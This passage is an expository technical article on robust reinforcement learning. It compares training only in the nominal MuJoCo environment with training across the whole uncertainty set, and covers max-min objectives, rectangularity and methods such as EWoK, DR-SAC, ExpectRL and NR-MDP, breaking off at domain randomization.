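# Training on the full uncertainty set or only the nominal environment in robust reinforcement learning

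## What are the nominal environment and the uncertainty set?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent usually trains in a simulator and then has to work in a slightly different environment, where the floor might be slicker or the robot heavier than the designers assumed. Robust reinforcement learning methods aim to train agents that still perform well despite such differences. Some methods train the agent only in the version of the environment that the designers expect, and build caution into the learning rule. Others train it across the whole range of versions it might meet. Much of the evidence on which approach works better comes from simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

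### A walking robot as a decision process

One of those robots, Walker, is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane and has to walk forward. It is one of six tasks in *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning. Suppose the designers know everything about Walker except the mass of its torso and the friction of the floor.

The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (for Walker, 17 numbers giving the positions and velocities of its parts), a set of actions (six torques, one per hinge), a reward for each step, and a transition kernel. The transition kernel $P$ gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Torso mass and floor friction affect the kernel, since the same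 torque in the same posture moves a heavy robot differently from a light one.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Since runs vary, what matters is the expected return, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes as

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

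The number depends on both the policy $\pi$ and the kernel $P$. Ordinary reinforcement learning holds $P$ fixed and searches for the best $\pi$.

The experiments often use a critic, a replay buffer and an algorithm called TD3. The critic is a learned function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the future return of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and the algorithm draws random batches from it to update the critic and the policy. TD3 is a standard algorithm that uses both for tasks with continuous actions, such as torques. It trains a policy network to pick actions to which the critic assigns high values. Because a single critic tends to overestimate, TD3 trains two and uses the lower estimate to compute the learning target. TD3 does not account for uncertainty in the environment, so most comparisons use it as the non-robust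 baseline.

In nominal-only training, every transition in the replay buffer comes from a single environment, whereas in full-set training the transitions come from many.

### The max-min objective

The nominal environment is the reference version of the task, with default physical parameters. For Walker, *RRLS* lists a floor friction of 0.7 and a torso mass of 3.53. The uncertainty set, written $\mathcal{P}$, contains all the versions of the task that the policy must be robust to. In the two-parameter Walker task, friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0 and torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0. Any environment in the set other than the nominal one is a perturbed environment.

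The max-min objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

A policy's worst-case return is the lowest return it gets in any environment in the uncertainty set. The robust objective is to find the policy whose worst-case return is highest. By this standard, a gait that earns 3,000 everywhere is better than one that earns 5,000 on the default floor and 200 on a slick one.

The idea goes back at least to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. Its modern form comes from Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both papers address the problem that people estimate transition probabilities from limited data, and the policy that is optimal for the estimate can do badly if the estimate is slightly off. An earlier technical-report version of Iyengar's paper, Iyengar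 (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, includes a small trial, which Iyengar called preliminary, on randomly generated problems about when to stop a process. With the uncertainty set sized for 95% confidence, the robust policy lost roughly 15% of its value under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy.

Computing a max-min policy by trying every policy against every kernel is hopeless. The robust Bellman equation breaks the problem into single steps:

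$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the best worst-case return obtainable from state $s$, $a$ is the action, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of next-state distributions $p$ that the uncertainty set allows after taking $a$ in $s$. The expectation is over next states $s'$ drawn from $p$. The brackets contain the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation is the special case where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains only one distribution, so the minimum disappears. In both cases, one can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, which multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$ each time.

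An example with invented numbers shows how the minimum can change the agent's choice. Suppose being upright has value 100, having fallen has value 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A long stride gives an immediate reward of 5, and a short one gives 2. In the nominal environment, Walker stays upright with probability 0.95 after a long stride and 0.97 after a short one. The long stride is then worth $5+0.9\times95=90.5$ and the short one 89.3, so the ordinary agent takes the long stride. Now suppose the uncertainty set allows the probability of staying upright to fall to 0.70 after a long stride but only to 0.92 after a short one. The worst-case values are 68 and 84.8, so the robust agent takes the short stride.

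### Static and dynamic adversaries

Researchers often describe the minimum as the move of an adversary who picks the environment to hurt the agent. The adversary is a way to describe worst cases, but how often the adversary can choose matters. A static adversary picks one environment for the whole episode, such as one with a slick floor. A dynamic adversary picks again at every step, after seeing the current state and the agent's action. The robust Bellman equation describes the dynamic version because it takes a new minimum at each state.

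Iyengar proved that under certain conditions the difference between a static and a dynamic adversary does not matter. If the policy depends only on the current state, a dynamic adversary gains nothing by changing its choice between two visits to the same state-action pair, because the worst choice on the first visit is still the worst on the second. However, the static adversary in this proof can choose a separate distribution for every state-action pair, as long as it does not change the choice later. A slick floor does not allow such separate choices, because it is slick everywhere.

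The difference also matters if the policy has memory. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible kernels. In both, one action leads from the start state to a state with reward 1, the other leads to a state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The kernels differ in which action leads to which state, and the agent does not know which kernel it faces. The best memoryless policy chooses between the actions with equal probability every time. A policy with memory can choose randomly once, observe which state it reaches, and take the right action from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$, the guaranteed return is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. Likewise, a walker that remembered its last few steps could infer from a slip that the floor was slick. Standard robust policies take only the current state as input, so they need one gait that works on every floor.

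### Rectangularity

These results rely on the uncertainty set being rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice at one state-action pair (or, in a weaker version, one state) doesn't limit its choices at the others. Formally, the set is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair or state. A practical test is whether combining any two kernels in the set, using the transitions of one in some states and those of the other in the rest, always gives a kernel that is also in the set.

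Walker fails this test. Splicing the kernels for torso masses of 1 and 5 can give a kernel in which the torso is light whenever the left foot is down and heavy whenever the right foot is down. No single torso mass produces that kernel, because the same mass governs the transitions in every state. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a pendulum of unknown mass and rod length. Any set spanned by a few physical parameters that each affect many states will fail the test too.

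Iyengar's 2002 report has an appendix on cases where rectangularity is the wrong assumption. In one of them, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion, and information about a single draw arrives in two stages. There is only one urn, but rectangularity allows its contents to differ between the stages. Whether allowing such changes is harmless can depend on the timescale. In Iyengar's routing example, a driver who returns to the same junction may well find that the delays have changed, but a data packet returns so quickly that they probably have not.

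Researchers keep the rectangularity assumption mainly because computation is hard without it. Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known or expected. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) write the dynamics as a nominal part plus a deviation controlled by parameters. This form suits robots well, but they still derive a rectangularity result to support their convergence analysis.

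Deep reinforcement learning mostly uses a compromise. According to the time-constrained paper by Zouitine and colleagues, the main algorithms describe the environment by a parameter vector but let the adversary pick a new vector at every step. The resulting policies tend to be overcautious because they guard against changes such as a walking robot's torso tripling in mass between one footfall and the next. To address this, the paper limits how far the parameters can move per step.

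### Balls of distributions and boxes of parameters

The phrase "uncertainty set" covers two rather different objects in this literature, and the comparison between training methods runs across both.

Theoretical work mostly uses a ball around the nominal kernel $\hat P$:

$$\{P : D\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\hat P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } s,a\}.$$

$D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\epsilon$ is the radius. The set is rectangular because the limit applies to each state-action pair separately. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, $\sum_{s'} p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$, where $p$ is the candidate distribution and $q$ the nominal one. With this divergence, one can set the radius so that the ball contains the true kernel at a chosen level of confidence.

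Balls are attractive because they simplify computing the worst case. For relative-entropy balls, Iyengar reduces the inner minimum to a search over a single number, using only averages under the nominal distribution. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003), the conference version of the other founding paper, reports practically no extra computation. In Iyengar's trials on 500-state problems with a related ball, the robust method took about as many iterations as the ordinary method and a little under twice the time. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) similarly shows that, for balls defined by ordinary norms, the worst case amounts to a penalty term added to the usual update. Nominal-only methods usually assume a ball because, if the worst case depends only on nominal quantities, an agent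 can in principle estimate it without leaving the nominal environment.

In the MuJoCo benchmarks, the uncertainty set is instead a box, with a range for each of one, two or three simulator parameters. These are some of the ranges in *RRLS*.

| Task | Parameter | Nominal value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | floor friction | 0.7 | 0.1 to 4.0 |
| Walker | torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 5.0 |
| Ant | torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
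| HalfCheetah | torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1 to 7.0 |
| Hopper | torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| HumanoidStandup | torso mass | 8.32 | 0.1 to 16.0 |

The ranges are wide. Ant's torso can be nine times its nominal mass, and Walker's floor can have a seventh of its nominal friction. Only HumanoidStandup has a nominal value near the middle of its range, so the common description of the nominal kernel as the center of the uncertainty set is mostly wrong here. Hopper's nominal torso mass, as listed, is above its entire range, so an agent that trains only in the nominal Hopper trains with a heavier torso than any it will face in the test.

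A box and a ball also differ in which next states they allow. A relative-entropy ball can only change the probabilities of next states that the nominal kernel already produces. Changing the friction, as a box allows, can send the robot to a state that the nominal kernel never produces from that posture and torque. So a method could solve its ball problem perfectly and still do badly on the box, and a nominal-only method's poor benchmark score may be partly due to optimizing over the wrong set as well as to missing data.

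Benchmarks estimate worst-case return on a grid over the box. The usual protocol takes ten evenly spaced values per parameter, which gives up to 1,000 environments. It runs the trained policy for several episodes in each environment and reports the lowest average return. The parameters stay fixed during each episode, so the policy faces a static adversary in testing even if it trained against a dynamic one.

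### The claim that nominal data is not enough

Two papers from June 2024, which share three authors, argue against training only in the nominal environment. In one of them, *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024) introduced ExpectRL, a version of TD3 whose single critic learns a low expectile (a pessimistic kind of mean) instead of the ordinary mean. When trained only in the nominal environment, ExpectRL generally did worse on the robust tasks than M2TD3, which trains a policy against adversarial parameters from across the uncertainty set. Their explanation is that sampling the whole set lets an algorithm "get knowledge from dangerous trajectories" and so generalize better. They consider the comparison unfair to ExpectRL, which had only nominal samples, so they also tested it with domain randomization, which draws a new environment for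 each episode.

*RRLS* makes a broader claim. Zouitine and colleagues divide practical robust algorithms into those that interact only with the nominal kernel and those that can sample from the entire set. They call the nominal-only class more mathematically founded, but say that it cannot exploit transitions from elsewhere and "consequently exhibits lower performance." They make this claim in the related-work section without a citation, and their experiments hardly test it. Only two of the five algorithms they trained stay around the nominal kernel: plain TD3, which makes no attempt at robustness, and NR-MDP, in which an adversary interferes with the agent's actions while the physics stays at its default. They ran none of the ball-based methods they list under the same heading because, they say, such methods generally do not scale up to complex benchmarks.

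By definition, an agent cannot learn from transitions it never collects. The conclusion that follows "consequently" needs evidence, and for nominal-only methods designed to be robust, the two papers offer only the scores of NR-MDP, ExpectRL and ExpectRL's self-tuning variant.

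## How can an agent learn robustness from nominal samples alone?

If Walker's movements are slightly random, it will occasionally slip even on the default floor, and it would slip more often on a slicker one. An agent that trains only on the default floor can therefore prepare for the slicker one by weighting its few slips as if they were more common. Most nominal-only methods work roughly this way, but they differ in how they set the extra weight and in what they need from the nominal environment to compute it.

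### The worst case over a relative-entropy ball

Take the inner minimum of the robust Bellman equation for a single state-action pair. Let $q$ be the nominal distribution over next states, $p$ a candidate distribution, $V(s')$ the value of next state $s'$, and $\epsilon$ the radius of the ball. The adversary's problem is

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}\le\epsilon,\qquad \sum_{s'}p(s')=1.$$

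Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, solve it with Lagrange multipliers, which turn each constraint into a term with a price. With a price $\beta\ge0$ on the divergence and a multiplier $\mu$ on the total probability, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')+\beta\Big(\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}-\epsilon\Big)+\mu\Big(\sum_{s'}p(s')-1\Big).$$

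At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $p(s')$ is zero:

$$V(s')+\beta\Big(\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}+1\Big)+\mu=0.$$

Solving for $p(s')$ gives an exponential. The multiplier $\mu$ only scales it so that the probabilities sum to one, so

$$p(s')=\frac{q(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big].$$

The worst distribution is therefore the nominal one with each next state reweighted. The reweighting moves probability from high-value states to low-value ones, and it moves more when $\beta$ is small.

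The worst-case value follows in two more steps. Taking logarithms gives $\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}=-\frac{V(s')}{\beta}-\log Z$. Multiplying by $\beta\,p(s')$ and summing over next states shows that the expected value under $p$ plus $\beta$ times the divergence equals $-\beta\log Z$. What remains of the Lagrangian is $-\beta\log Z-\beta\epsilon$. For every $\beta$ this is a lower bound on the worst case, and because the problem is convex, the best of these bounds is exact:

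$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[V]=\max_{\beta\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\epsilon\Big\}.$$

This is the dual form, which is why Iyengar searches over a single number. It depends on the nominal environment only through the average of $e^{-V/\beta}$ over next states.

Suppose that the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so that its mean value is 9. The dual form then gives these worst cases:

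| Radius $\epsilon$ | Best $\beta$ | Probability of the bad outcome | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.10 | 9.00 |
| 0.044 | 12.3 | 0.20 | 8.00 |
| 0.164 | 7.2 | 0.31 | 6.92 |
| 0.511 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 2.303 or more | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the radius has reached $\log(1/0.1)$. At that size, the ball includes the distribution in which the bad outcome is certain, so a larger radius changes nothing.

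### Why one sample is not enough

The dual form needs an average over many next states that follow the same state and action, but an agent moving through its environment observes only one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use that single draw because its target is a plain average, which single draws match on average. The dual form takes the logarithm of an average, so an estimate from a single draw is biased. With one observed next state, the expression inside the maximum becomes $V(s')-\beta\epsilon$, which is largest at $\beta=0$, where it equals $V(s')$. The robust update therefore reduces to the ordinary one. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show the same collapse for a family of divergences that has relative entropy as a limiting case.

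Small batches only partly fix this. In the example above, ten draws have a 35% chance of containing no bad outcome, and the estimated worst case is then 10. The estimate is also too high on average because the negative logarithm is convex, so an agent that uses it is less cautious than its radius implies.

Liu and colleagues (2022) remove the bias by combining estimates from batches of random size, using a simulator that can supply any number of samples from the same state-action pair. Liang and colleagues object that each update may need a very large batch. Their own algorithm learns from one continuous run in the nominal environment. For every state-action pair, it keeps a value estimate, an estimate of the dual variable (the counterpart of $\beta$), and running averages of the quantities inside the dual formula. The averages change fastest and the value estimate slowest, so the averages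 have roughly settled by the time the value estimate moves. Liang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when there are finitely many states and actions. But it relies on returning to the same pair many times, and a robot with continuous positions and torques almost never does.

The one-sample problem also depends on the choice of ball. It doesn't arise for balls based on total variation, another distance between distributions, because their dual form is linear in the nominal distribution. RFQI, an algorithm by Panaganti and colleagues (2022), uses this dual form. With relative entropy and continuous states, the agent needs some other source of repeated next states.

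### EWoK resamples next states from a simulator

Wang and colleagues get them by querying the simulator repeatedly. Their method is called EWoK, for "Estimates the Worst transition Kernel", and it leaves the learning rule alone. At each step the agent picks an action, and then:

1. The simulator draws $N$ possible next states $s^1,\dots,s^N$ from the nominal kernel, all from the same state and action.
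2. EWoK selects one of them with probability proportional to $e^{-v(s^i)/\kappa}$, where $v$ is the current value estimate and $\kappa$ is a constant that the user sets.
3. The episode continues from the selected state, and the transition goes into the replay buffer.
4. Any ordinary algorithm, such as TD3, trains on the buffer.

The weights have the same exponential form as the worst distribution, with $\kappa$ in place of $\beta$. If ten draws contain nine states worth 10 and one worth 0, and $\kappa$ is 7.2, EWoK selects the bad state with probability 0.31, as in the third row of the table. (Wang and colleagues also subtract the average value from each $v(s^i)$, but this cancels when the weights are normalized.) The buffer contains only transitions from the nominal environment, but in roughly the proportions that the worst kernel would give.

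The weights depend on the value function, which is random at the start of training. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the value estimate converges to the true robust value if each round computes the exact value under the current estimate of the worst kernel and then updates the kernel. Each round multiplies the distance to the robust value by at most $\gamma$. With a neural network, this holds only approximately. On a small grid with a cliff, where they could compute the robust optimum, EWoK learned a policy that was close to it and stayed away from the edge.

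The theory and the algorithm also treat $\kappa$ differently. In the theorem, each state-action pair has its own $\kappa$, tied to the radius of its ball. The algorithm uses one $\kappa$ everywhere, which fixes the penalty on divergence but lets the amount of divergence vary. The resampling barely changes anything when the possible next states have similar values, but the implied ball can be large when those values differ a lot. The right $\kappa$ also depends on the scale of the rewards.

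EWoK's main requirement is a simulator that can return to a state and sample from it $N$ times. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, although the extra samples added little running time in their experiments because the simulation was fast. The simulator must also be random, because a deterministic one would produce the same next state $N$ times and leave nothing to choose from. In their experiments with noise, Wang and colleagues added it to the state in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and to the action in the walking tasks, where noise in the state could produce a physically impossible posture.

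### DR-SAC samples next states from a learned model

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent has no simulator and learns only from a record of past transitions. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the relative-entropy dual to this setting with continuous actions. It modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for randomness, by replacing the expected next value in the critic's target with the dual form.

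The first of two obstacles was the search for $\beta$, which is fast for one state-action pair but slow for a million. DR-SAC trains a network $g(s,a)$ to output a good $\beta$ for any pair. This works because choosing the best function of the pair gives the same average over the dataset as choosing the best $\beta$ separately for every pair, if the class of functions is rich enough. In tests on Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a rod, the network version was about as robust as a version that solved for each $\beta$ separately, and it took under 2% of the training time.

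The second obstacle was the lack of repeated samples. Cui and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, on the recorded transitions. Given a state and an action, it generates a batch of plausible next states, and DR-SAC averages $e^{-V/g(s,a)}$ over the batch. The adversary can therefore only reweight next states that the model generates. In a deterministic simulator, each state and action lead to a single next state, so any spread in the generated states comes from the model's error. This error may not resemble the effect of a heavier torso or a stiffer joint.

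DR-SAC also assumes data with enough variety. Each dataset contained a million nominal transitions, and the policy that collected them took random actions 30% or 50% of the time. The convergence proof covers only finite action sets, so it doesn't apply to the continuous version of the algorithm, and the same is true of SAC. The radius also needs tuning. For Pendulum, Cui and colleagues tried ten values between 0.1 and 1.0 and kept the one with the best overall robustness. All the training data was nominal, but choosing the radius this way requires some access to perturbed environments.

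### ExpectRL builds the pessimism into the loss

Clavier and colleagues avoid the one-sample problem by using a different pessimistic average. The $\alpha$-expectile of a random quantity $X$ is the number $m$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L^{\alpha}(X-m)\big],\qquad L^{\alpha}(u)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,u^2 & \text{if } u\ge0,\\ (1-\alpha)\,u^2 & \text{if } u<0.\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=1/2$ this is ordinary squared error and $m$ is the mean. With $\alpha$ below 1/2, outcomes below the estimate count for more than outcomes above it, which pulls the estimate down. At the minimum the two sides balance:

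$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-m,0)\big]=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(m-X,0)\big].$$

Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The 0.2-expectile $m$ of this value solves $0.2\times0.9\times(10-m)=0.8\times0.1\times m$, so $m=6.92$. The ordinary mean would be 6.92 if the bad outcome had probability 0.31 instead of 0.1.

Because the expectile minimizes an average loss, a network can learn it by gradient descent from one next state at a time, just as it learns a mean. Statisticians call such quantities elicitable. According to Clavier and colleagues, expectiles are the only measures of risk that are elicitable, depend only on the distribution of outcomes, and are also coherent. Coherence is what connects them to robustness, because every coherent measure equals the lowest mean over some set of distributions. For expectiles with $\alpha$ at or below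 1/2, the set contains every distribution $p$ for which some number $\eta>0$ satisfies

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\ \le\ \frac{p(s')}{q(s')}\ \le\ \eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

The adversary can increase the probability of one next state relative to another by a factor of at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 4 for $\alpha=0.2$. In the example, the adversary multiplies the probability of the bad outcome by 3.08 and that of the good one by 0.77, a ratio of 4, which is the maximum allowed.

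With two outcomes, the 0.2-expectile matches a relative-entropy ball of radius 0.164, but with more outcomes the two differ. The worst distribution in the ball gives steadily more weight to worse states, while an expectile has only two multipliers, one for states below $m$ and one for states above it. The expectile gives a catastrophic fall and a slight stumble the same multiplier if both are below $m$.

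ExpectRL applies the expectile at every step. Its Bellman operator is

$$(T_\alpha Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,m_\alpha\big(V(s')\big),\qquad s'\sim q(\cdot|s,a).$$

Raising every next-state value by some amount raises the expectile by the same amount, and raising only some of them never lowers it. Repeated updates therefore converge, as they do for the robust Bellman equation. Clavier and colleagues show that a policy's expectile value equals its lowest ordinary value over all kernels that satisfy the ratio bounds, and that the best expectile value equals the max-min value over the same set. Their proof adapts a theorem by Zhang and colleagues (2023) on decision processes with risk-averse objectives. The bounds apply separately to each state-action pair, so the set is rectangular and the adversary is dynamic. The update therefore applies pessimism at every step, and the resulting value is not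 the expectile of the whole return.

ExpectRL changes only the critic side of TD3, but the paper's critic loss probably has a sign error. Clavier and colleagues define the expectile with the sample minus the estimate, as above, but write the loss as $L^\alpha(Q-y)$, where $y$ is the target. For $\alpha$ below 1/2, this puts more weight on targets above the estimate. In the example it would give 9.73, which is higher than the mean. The correct loss is $L^\alpha(y-Q)$, which matches the paper's treatment of a low $\alpha$ as pessimistic throughout.

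The theorem assumes random next states and exact values. A replay buffer rarely contains two transitions from exactly the same state and action, so a critic trained on it pools nearby ones. The expectile loss then acts on all the variation among their targets, including variation from small differences in posture or from exploration noise. The resulting caution may well be useful, but it isn't the same as robustness over the theorem's ratio-bounded set.

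Clavier and colleagues consider $\alpha$ easier to interpret and choose than the penalty weights in other methods, though they concede that the set of distributions behind it is not very interpretable. Their self-tuning variant, AutoExpectRL, picks among four values from 0.2 to 0.5. Its networks have a separate output for each value, and all four outputs learn from every batch. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm (a method for choosing among options with unknown rewards) selects the output that acts, and it favors that output more if the return improves on the previous episode. AutoExpectRL needs no perturbed environments, but its feedback is the return in the nominal environment, so it selects the $\alpha$ that works best there, which need not be the most robust one.

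### Adversaries that redirect the agent

Reweighting is limited to the next states that follow the chosen action. A contamination set is somewhat wider. It assumes that the environment behaves nominally with probability $1-R$, and that with probability $R$ an adversary picks the next state. Earlier versions let the adversary pick any state at all. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider this implausible, because a gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not to an arbitrary one. They restrict the adversary to neighboring states, meaning states that the nominal environment can reach in one step under *some* action. In terms of rewards (they use costs), the robust target is

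$$r(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[V(s')]+\gamma R\min_{s'\in N(s)}V(s'),$$

where $N(s)$ is the set of neighbors of $s$. If the bad state in the running example is the worst neighbor, $R=0.2$ lowers the value from 9 to 7.2. The expectation causes no trouble with single samples because it appears without a logarithm. The minimum is harder, since nobody can list the neighbors of a continuous state. Hwang and Hong train a second, pessimistic agent on nominal samples to find it.

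Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary act through the robot's own motors. In NR-MDP, the noisy-action version, the agent proposes an action $a$, the adversary proposes $\bar a$, and the robot executes the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

In NR-MDP, $\alpha$ is the adversary's share of control and is unrelated to expectiles. If the agent chooses a torque of 1, the adversary chooses −1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the hinge receives a torque of 0.8. A related version, PR-MDP, gives the adversary full control with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise gives the agent full control. Tessler and colleagues compare PR-MDP to a sudden push and NR-MDP to a constant opposing force, such as the extra load of a heavier body.

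Training uses three networks. A critic estimates the return of the executed action, the agent's policy follows the critic's gradient upward, and the adversary's policy follows it downward. Unlike the reweighting methods, this approach works even if the simulator is deterministic, because a different torque leads to a different next state.

The user only has to specify $\alpha$, not an uncertainty set. For PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues show that $\alpha$ implicitly defines a rectangular set. Each kernel in the set is a mixture that gives weight $1-\alpha$ to the nominal kernel and $\alpha$ to the kernel that results when some other policy is in control. They acknowledge that this set can't represent every kind of perturbation. The theory for NR-MDP is weaker. The optimal policy may need to be stochastic, but their algorithm learns a deterministic one, and they describe the algorithm as a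 heuristic.

In one experiment, they trained the agent against the adversary as usual but collected the data with the agent's actions alone, so the adversary appeared only in the learning rule. NR-MDP kept most of its improvement, and including the adversary during data collection added only a little stability. The closely related PR-MDP lost its advantage without the adversary's actions in the data, so it depended on disturbed trajectories even though the physics stayed fixed.

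Tuning was a problem here as well. Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, by testing on body masses not used in training. Slight changes to these settings could radically change NR-MDP's performance. Too strong an adversary can also make the task unlearnable, which is one explanation they give for PR-MDP doing worse than the non-robust baseline at balancing an inverted pendulum.

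### Robustness as regularization

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) derives the penalty, called a regularizer, that can replace the adversary when the uncertainty set is a ball defined by an ordinary norm.

Uncertain rewards are the easiest case. Suppose the adversary can add $\delta(a)$ to the reward of each action $a$ in state $s$, as long as the vector $\delta$ has length at most $\rho$. If the agent picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, its expected reward changes by $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\delta(a)$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this change is at least $-\rho\,\|\pi_s\|$, where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities. The adversary reaches that bound by pointing $\delta$ directly against $\pi_s$ at full length $\rho$. With four actions, $\|\pi_s\|$ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same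 action and 0.5 for one that picks uniformly. The penalty $\rho\,\|\pi_s\|$ therefore favors spreading probability across actions, which makes sense when the adversary must choose $\delta$ before the agent draws its action.

The same argument works for transitions. If the kernel in state $s$ can deviate by a vector of length at most $\epsilon$, the robust value of a policy satisfies

$$v(s)=\underbrace{r^\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]}_{\text{nominal}}-\rho\,\|\pi_s\|-\gamma\,\epsilon\,\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|,$$

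where $r^\pi(s)$ is the policy's expected reward in $s$. The penalty now depends on the value function as well as the policy, hence "twice regularized". Derman and colleagues checked the result on a 5-by-5 grid. Evaluating a policy with the penalty gave the same values as solving the adversary's problem at every step, and took 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8.

This partly explains why some standard algorithms are more robust than expected. Derman and colleagues derive SAC's bonus for randomness from protection against a particular, policy-dependent set of reward changes. They stress that penalizing only the policy protects against uncertain rewards but not uncertain dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine had argued that the bonus also protects against some changes in dynamics, but Derman and colleagues consider that link weak and specific to certain uncertainty sets.

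The convergence guarantee for uncertain transitions requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal S|})$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 10,000 states, that limit is about 0.0001. Wang and colleagues also criticize the method for implicitly assuming that the state space is not very large. A different norm can remove the dependence on the number of states, but the limit still tightens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The ball is also crude because it doesn't require the perturbed probabilities to sum to one. As a result, the penalty grows with the size of the values, not just with how much they differ between next states.

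Derman and colleagues prove less about learning from samples than about planning with a known model. When only the rewards are uncertain, they derive a policy gradient that is an average over states and actions visited in the nominal environment, so an agent can learn a robust policy from nominal transitions alone. They could not extend this gradient to uncertain transitions, because the penalty and the value function then depend on each other.

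## How do methods that train across the set choose their environments?

Nominal-only methods have to infer from nominal data what a bad environment would be like. An agent that can change the simulator's settings can train in bad environments directly. But it can only train in one environment at a time, and even the two-parameter Walker task allows infinitely many combinations of friction and torso mass, so every full-set method needs a rule for choosing the next environment. Some methods choose at random, while others train an adversary to find environments in which the current policy does badly. The methods also differ in whether the critic receives the environment's parameters as input.

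Below, $\omega$ is the vector of uncertain parameters (such as friction and torso mass), $\Omega$ is the box of values $\omega$ can take, and $P_\omega$ is the simulator's transition kernel when its parameters are set to $\omega$.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization (DR) draws the parameters uniformly. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), which proposes a more selective version, describes the standard loop:

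1. At the start of each episode, draw each parameter uniformly from its range.
2. Set the simulator to those values and run the policy until the episode ends.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm and return to step 1.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push objects in a simulator whose dynamics they randomized. The arm did about as well in reality as in simulation.

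DR maximizes the average return over the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{U}(\Omega)}\big[R(\pi,P_\omega)\big],$$

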